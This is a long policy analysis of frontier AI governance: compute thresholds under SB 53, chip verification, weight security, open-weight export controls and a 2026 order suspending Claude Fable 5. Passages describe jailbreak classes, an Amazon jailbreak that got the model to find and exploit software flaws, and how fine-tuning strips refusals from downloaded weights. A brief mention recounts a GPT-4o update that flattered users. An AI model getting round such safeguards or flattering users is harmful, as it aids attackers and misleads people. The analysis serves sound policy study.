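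SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

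A developer can estimate the operations in a pretraining run before it starts:

operations ≈ 6 × weights in use × pieces of text

Training takes about six operations per weight in use for each piece of text, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is only a third of the EU threshold, yet the model was one of the best open-weight models of its time.

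The number of chips depends on how fast they work and how long the developer can wait. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

If better algorithms make training six times as efficient, the same capability needs about 4,800 chips. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

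| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| The same capability after a sixfold gain | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| The same capability after two sixfold gains | 800 | 1 megawatt |

A 40-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, but many ordinary buildings use one megawatt. After two such efficiency gains, the run would need only slightly more chips than a Chinese company can now rent from one data centre without triggering the new export rule. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, those gains would take two years, though their range is wide enough that the time could be much shorter or longer.

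Even 29,000 chips is a small share of what the leading companies have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic alone probably had over a million. A training run at the California threshold would have used less than 3 percent of Anthropic's chips for 100 days.

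### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases "considerably less". He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that an Anthropic researcher later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, so it seems comparable with the amount that SB 53 counts.

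A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models therefore misses most of one leading company's models in 2026. The immediate effect on Anthropic may be small. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic still has duties under SB 53. It also supported the law and publishes safety reports on smaller models. But a less cautious company could build a comparable model and have no duties under the law.

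The disclosure also weakens the claim that anyone can quantify compute. The developer can do so from its records, but outside analysts had only indirect evidence and got the answer wrong. A regulator enforcing a threshold needs access to those records or an independent way to check them.

Measuring pretraining more closely would not fix the problem. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation settings differed, so the scores are not perfectly comparable. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may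 bring its own alignment risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research is done by AI.

Training thresholds also exclude the compute used to run a model. A model with 100 billion weights in use needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token (a short piece of text). If it reasons through a million tokens before answering, it uses 2 × 10^17 operations, or roughly eight minutes of one chip's time at the rate used above (longer in practice, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train). Long reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a user can get much better results from a model without any increase in its training compute.

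Running models at scale is another matter. Thousands of copies working for months need thousands of chips, and limits on chips or rented computing restrict that just as they restrict training. This is a good reason to regulate total capacity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of research speed. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which progress depends on the labour of people and AI systems, and on the compute for testing their ideas:

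progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 percent, even if no single training run was large. A limit on research compute would therefore cover activity that falls below a per-model threshold. It would be harder to enforce because someone would have to check which of a company's chips were used for research and which were used to serve customers.

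Thresholds are still useful as a first filter. A developer can tell before training starts whether it will cross one, and a university or small company can usually see at once that it will not. But thresholds are hard to keep current. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold tied to the capability that 10^26 operations produce today would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. That is less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, so the threshold would cover a growing number of modest companies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and Kaplan's figures are a reason to start with the compute threshold. A test based on revenue or total spending would last longer, though it would miss a small laboratory that gives away a dangerous model.

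### Checking where chips are and what they do

Better verification would help with both smuggling and thresholds. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that some verification proposals were already in trials while others needed basic research, and their maturity still varies widely.

| Check | How it works | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners report each chip's serial number and every resale | Needs no new technology |
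| Reports from cloud companies | Providers report customers who use very large amounts of compute | Providers already hold most of the data |
| Location checks | The chip answers a coded message, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Software exists, but few rules require it |
| Workload classification | Power use and network traffic indicate whether chips are training a model | Research, and vulnerable to disguise |
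| Replaying part of a training run | Inspectors repeat a sample of the work and compare the results | Research |
| Remote locks | Chips stop working, or stop working together, without authorisation | Needs new, secure hardware |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply four milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 400 km away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so honest owners may have to explain some false alarms.

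The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. A smuggler who extracted the key could use another machine in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China, so the security of the location check depends on the hardware that protects the key. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check for exported chips. Such a check would make a case like Megaspeed's much easier to investigate if the suspicion is that chips physically moved to China, but it would not show who was renting chips that stayed where they were.

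Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and constantly exchanging data, while customers' requests arrive unevenly, so a cloud company can often guess which kind of work it is hosting without reading anyone's data. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at problems, which is a lot like answering requests.

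Replaying part of a run would give stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them on trusted chips and compares the result with the second copy. Small differences in how chips round numbers complicate the comparison, and the inspector has to use the training data without learning the developer's secrets. The method resembles nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors test a sample of the operator's figures, and it has the same weakness. Checking a declared training run can't reveal an undeclared one on other chips, just as visits to Iraq's declared sites did not reveal its secret nuclear programme.

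Kaplan's disclosure has made undeclared training runs a more serious concern. backslashN points out that Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, more unmonitored clusters are large enough. Another commenter infers that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in development could not last as long.

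Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods since then are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it. By the calculation above, the project would have to find 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts of power for 100 days without anyone noticing. Another sixfold gain in efficiency would reduce both the chips and the power to a sixth of those amounts.

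## Model weights: secrecy, export rules and open release

A group that can't find 29,000 chips for 100 days to train a model could instead obtain the weights of a finished one, and would then need only enough chips to run it. Weights, like enriched uranium, are expensive to make. A study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

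Unlike uranium, weights cost almost nothing to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take

(2.8 × 10^12 × 8) / 10^10 = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be stolen without anything going missing, because the thief takes a copy. The developer also can't get the copies back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, because the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but existing copies would keep working. Weights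 can therefore be controlled only while few people hold them.

### Guarding closed weights

RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture but not several terabytes of numbers. Most employees also only need to use the model, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that returns only answers. After interviewing 32 experts from government and industry, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, each matched to the kind of attacker it should stop.

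| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days and $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
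| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

Companies move up the scale by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and watching those people more closely. Because the file is so large, they can also slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic. If a data centre limits it to 10 megabits per second, copying Kimi K3 takes 26 days instead of 37 minutes, which gives security staff time to notice. RAND's experts thought reaching SL5 would take years of new security research and help from government.

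None of the known leaks required anything close to a state's resources. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leaked model that was among the most capable of its time. In March 2023 Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on file-sharing networks about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks happened after the developer had sent the weights to outsiders.

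The leading companies describe their own security less precisely than RAND does. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, roughly SL3, and said it did not cover the most sophisticated states. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's levels in its safety framework for models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which they should guard against non-state attackers and insiders. None of the companies claims in these statements that it could already stop a determined major power.

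### Export classification 4E091

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could send such weights to China, Russia or other countries under an arms embargo, and that elsewhere only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

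The rule did not apply to published weights, because the published-information exclusion already covered them. A company that needed a licence to store a model's weights in a guarded building in Poland could therefore post the same weights online without one, making them available to anyone, including the Chinese army. The rule would still have governed where the leading American companies kept their best models, since they had strong commercial reasons not to publish them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in concluding that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic.

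Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes another exemption, for closed models that were above the threshold but less powerful than the best open-weight model. This was sensible, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it made the control's scope depend on what other developers released. With open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on general tests, the control would have covered most closed models only briefly.

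The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. 4E091 was still not being enforced in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By then the Commerce Department had briefly restricted foreign access to two models on Anthropic's servers, a legally novel kind of control.

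### How Chinese companies came to lead open release

Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models until early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Llama 4 fell short of expectations when it came out that April. Alibaba's Qwen models then spread widely, followed by models from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and Moonshot. Meta kept its Muse Spark 1.1 model closed in 2026 but plans to publish the weights of the next version.

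*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that publishing model weights helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and talented staff. Publishing them also helps companies that have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next model, because customers can run the published model on someone else's chips. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged these open releases, which now worry American officials.

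The companies also make money from the models. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will rent its cloud computers. Moonshot lets most people use Kimi K3 for free but requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Revenue from Moonshot's own paid service has reportedly tripled since the release (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Sharma compares the strategy to Huawei's rise in telecoms, when cheap Chinese state credit let countries buy Huawei's expensive equipment and left them dependent on the company. The comparison is weaker for the weights, since a customer can keep a downloaded model forever and can switch to another. Sharma accepts this, but expects dependence to come from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that build up around a family of models.

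The usual measure of Chinese models' popularity is their share of downloads on Hugging Face, which was 41 percent over a year. This measure is rough because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated system may download the same file every day. Other evidence also suggests that Chinese models are popular. American start-ups and large companies build on them, and the main regional models in South-East Asia deliberately mix Chinese and American models to avoid depending on either country.

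### What survives in a downloaded model

A developer that runs its own model can check each question and answer, and can suspend a customer. Someone who downloads the model can run it without these checks, so any protection has to be in the weights. The user can change those too by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on new examples.

| Safeguard | How well it lasts once a user has the weights |
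|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | The user can switch them off |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | A little fine-tuning removes it |
| Training the model to "unlearn" a dangerous subject | Independent testers have undone the best methods in several hundred steps of fine-tuning |
| Leaving the subject out of the pretraining data | Some versions have lasted thousands of steps |

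Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining works best because the model never learns it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, who also helped write the review by Casper and colleagues, led a study that filtered out text about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute and greatly reduced what the model knew about the subject, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that a filter it applied to gpt-oss did not work, so success seems to depend on the details of the filtering.

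Filtering suits a whole scientific field better than an attitude such as willingness to insult people. It may not suit hacking at all, because the same knowledge helps people find flaws and fix them. O'Brien's team also found that its model could answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering protects fairly well against a casual user, but probably does little to hinder someone who has the missing text and knows how to train a model.

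According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Developers who test only the unmodified model learn little about the version a determined user will end up with.

### The proposals of 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and reports soon followed that the Trump administration was considering restrictions. Sharma lists as possible restrictions sanctions, an Entity List designation for Moonshot, and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models.

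Supporters of restrictions make a commercial argument as well as a security one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of taking American intellectual property, meaning that they had trained on the outputs of American models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that free models discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if the best closed models are as valuable as Ball says, customers will keep paying for them, which is a good answer to the commercial argument but doesn't address the security one.

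The security evidence on Kimi K3 is mixed. Webster cites a joint analysis in which the US and British governments rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes banning open models as a class but wants all models tested before release, whether open or closed, American or foreign. The government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Critics say testing them is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is partly true, since in 2023 researchers removed them from an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents.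 But OpenAI could monitor and change that service, while a developer has no such control over a downloaded model. A better answer is to have reviewers fine-tune the model themselves and judge it by the result.

Tiered release would make publication depend on the results of such tests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A developer could begin with hosted access, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them if no alarming problems emerged. Some technical options between hosting and publication, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, are available but slow or unproven. The bigger weakness, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, is that one company can freely publish the kind of model that a more careful company has withheld.

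*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risk afterwards if applied "only at the right chokepoints".

### Download sites, cloud hosts and business users

Hugging Face is an American company and would obey an American order to remove a model. MacCarthy thinks such an order would push dangerous models into the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would not go. But the people who worry governments most are willing to look there. When LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies stayed in circulation. An order could also come too late. Copying Kimi K3 takes less than an hour, and officials were still debating what to do more than five weeks after Moonshot published it.

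A site would also have to recognise modified versions, and a fine-tuned copy no longer matches the original file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Researchers can often work out a model's ancestry from its weights, so a site could find many of the copies, though probably not all.

Cloud hosts are a better control point, at least for the largest models. Running Kimi K3 well takes a rack of expensive chips that most people would have to rent, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are subject to American law. Moonshot's licence already targets large hosts for payment, which suggests that a government could find them too. A host that offers a model as a service knows which model it is running, but one that only rents out chips may not, and would need to inspect its customers' work or rely on their word.

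This control also weakens with time. If models that can run on a consumer graphics card continue to trail the frontier by a year or less, a rule for cloud hosts would delay access to a given capability by perhaps a year for people without their own data centre, unless they used a host abroad.

Rules for business users are the easiest to enforce, but they are the least relevant to deliberate misuse because someone planning a biological attack has no reason to obey them. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for example, the annual defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such rules make sense if the worry is hidden behaviour in a Chinese model or dependence on a foreign supplier.

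An Entity List designation would restrict what American companies could supply to Moonshot, such as chips. It would not cover downloading a file that Moonshot has already published, because a download supplies Moonshot with nothing. The designation might make the next Kimi model harder to train and discourage American companies from hosting the current one, but it would not remove any existing copies.

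### Whether weights are speech

American courts have protected some source code as speech, in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, but have not decided whether the same protection covers model weights. If it does, a law requiring permission to publish weights would be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in a language other engineers can read, and they discuss and teach them, but nobody writes weights or discusses them one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which instructs a machine and which the *Bernstein* appeal panel did not treat as speech. Scher works for MIRI, which wants strict limits on AI development, but the argument doesn't depend on that aim.

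There is also a reasonable case that publishing weights can be protected speech. Scientists study weights to learn how models work, and the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check a paper is communicating something, even if no one can read the file directly. The Third Circuit's test for code depends partly on who is communicating and why, so a court could protect that researcher and still let the government regulate a company that releases the same kind of file as a product. The Supreme Court may change the test if it hears the gun-file case.

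Moonshot, a foreign company acting abroad, has no First Amendment rights of its own, but its American users may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Sanctions face a further obstacle, because the main US sanctions law bars the president from blocking imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that provision when they stopped a ban on TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

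In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, and proposes building its protections into any licensing system for weights either way. Such safeguards usually follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It requires officials to decide within a short, fixed time and, if they want to stop publication, to go to court promptly and prove their case. Courts also expect a licensing law to set clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike.

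Vagle's approach is prudent because a system built this way could survive either ruling. It would require new legislation, since current export law largely shields licensing decisions from judicial review. It would also leave little time for testing, since fine-tuning a large model and checking it for dangerous abilities can take weeks. A law could allow for this by requiring developers to submit a model well before its planned release.

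Limits on publishing research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, which would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves risk out of sight, because users turn to unofficial copies, foreign hosts and smuggled chips. Countries without large data centres also lose their most practical way to run AI under their own control. Gomes would let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the chips that run them, for example by having hardware record large training jobs.

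The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade inconvenient rules, but not that dangerous use rises as a result. Little oversight is lost when someone switches from one downloaded model to another, because no provider can see how either is used on a private computer. The argument is stronger against limits on hosted models, where the provider can see what its customers do. The hardware safeguards would also take years to reach most of the chips in use.

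*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, gives a more direct example. Z.ai released its GLM 5.2 model on June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models worldwide. Z.ai's founder used the occasion to criticise sudden restrictions, and hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how to remove the new model's safety controls. The timing shows that a substitute was ready, but the model must have been finished before the order, and R Street gives no figures for how many people switched.

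American limits on open release would probably send many legitimate users to Chinese models, which are already the best open models available. The effect of any American rule therefore depends heavily on Chinese policy. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to stop open releases, because it already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on. A cyberattack on China using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that one could help create a pathogen, seems more likely to persuade it to stop. Chinese officials may also feel they can wait, because their companies trail the leading American ones, which should run into new dangers first.

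In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. On October 16, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export China would prohibit or restrict. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

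Open releases continued. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month, and an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had clearance to take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). If the draft becomes law, Chinese officials will face the same difficulty that Western governments had with intrusion software in 2013. A general model that is good at programming is also good at finding flaws in programs, so officials will have to decide whether publishing its weights counts as exporting a restricted tool.

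## Hosted access: who may use a model the developer still runs

Hosted access lets a company sell a model's answers to anyone in the world while keeping its weights secret. The model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud partner's. Customers type questions into a website or send them from their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange messages. The developer is in much the same position as a DNA supplier, which sees each order before filling it. The developer can also withdraw the product from every customer at once, which no DNA supplier can do. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from all customers.

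### Controls on the server

| Control | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who customers are | Banned buyers and people who return after losing an account | Borrowed identities, resellers and dishonest staff at an approved company |
| Filtering requests and answers | Requests that look dangerous | Disguised requests, and a dangerous task cut into harmless-looking pieces |
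| Monitoring use over time | Patterns across many requests | Work spread over many accounts or several providers |
| Closing accounts | Further use by a known abuser | Answers the abuser already has, and the abuser's next account |
| Releasing to chosen users | Everyone who is not on the list | Misuse by someone who is |
| Withdrawing the model | All further use | Earlier answers, and other companies' models |

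Providers can learn little about a user from an email address and a payment card, and they can't reliably determine citizenship, so most depend heavily on filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

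Switching to a weaker model inconveniences an innocent user fairly little, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that one session in 10,000 came from an attacker and that the classifiers flagged 5 percent of sessions, including that one. They would flag 500 sessions to catch one attack. If Anthropic closed the account each time, it would lose 499 honest customers for every attacker.

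The false alarms are still a nuisance. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe found that Fable refused routine questions about patents because the patents covered drugs. Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry requests at first so that it could release the model sooner.

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies them by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocked only as a precaution, a narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Before the launch, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed.

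Monitoring is meant to catch what the filters miss. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and models of similar ability for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud, so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. The company promises to log every time a person looks at the data and not to train models on it. Businesses with confidential material may still object, and Anthropic admits that the policy has hurt it with customers. An attacker who spreads requests over more than 30 days may also avoid detection.

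Hosted access gives the provider power over honest customers too, since they can't inspect the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the day after the launch that the company had retreated from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". With a visible switch to Opus, customers at least know that a weaker model answered.

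Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards. At first, only selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied anywhere in the world and included foreign employees at Anthropic's American offices.

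Anthropic had no reliable way to sort customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutoff with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. A prosecutor could not have shut off PGP this way, because it ran on its users' own computers.

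The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. In his view, the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

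Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but if it is right, the order withdrew an ability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a developer outside American control.

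Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that the order was based on a phone call. Kessler said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such work. According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than the Amazon report.

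Security researchers were among those who lost access to the models. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group that runs public tests of AI systems, accepts that determined attackers can get past safeguards but points out that this is true of every language model. It adds that many of the programmers who maintain widely used free software are not US citizens and had come to rely on AI to fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

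Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline while Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Commerce lifted the licence requirement on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

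In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company falls short or circumstances change. The government thus used eighteen days of export control to gain a say in later releases that no statute gives it.

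### Whether a reply is an export

The order used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or consulting the other departments that normally review licences. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets BIS set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither ground easily justifies an order that also covered a programmer in Canada.

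The harder legal question is whether a customer who gets an answer from a hosted model has received an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it. A model that stays on an American server has not physically gone abroad. The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The old advisory opinions that left rented chips outside the export rules also cover remote use of software, and they are still on the bureau's website.

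Deemed-export rules exclude machine-readable object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. This weakens the government's position further, because a person who only receives a model's answers has much less to work with. Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, however, probably do receive controlled technology if the model is a controlled item.

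The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote use of controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency arguably already has, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over cloud services.

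The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If a foreign customer asks Fable how to build such a tool and gets working instructions, the customer has received text that is arguably controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this reading could cover dangerous outputs, and that a ban on all foreign access might then be justified as a precaution if the filters could not stop them. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, adds that officials who fear such a leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

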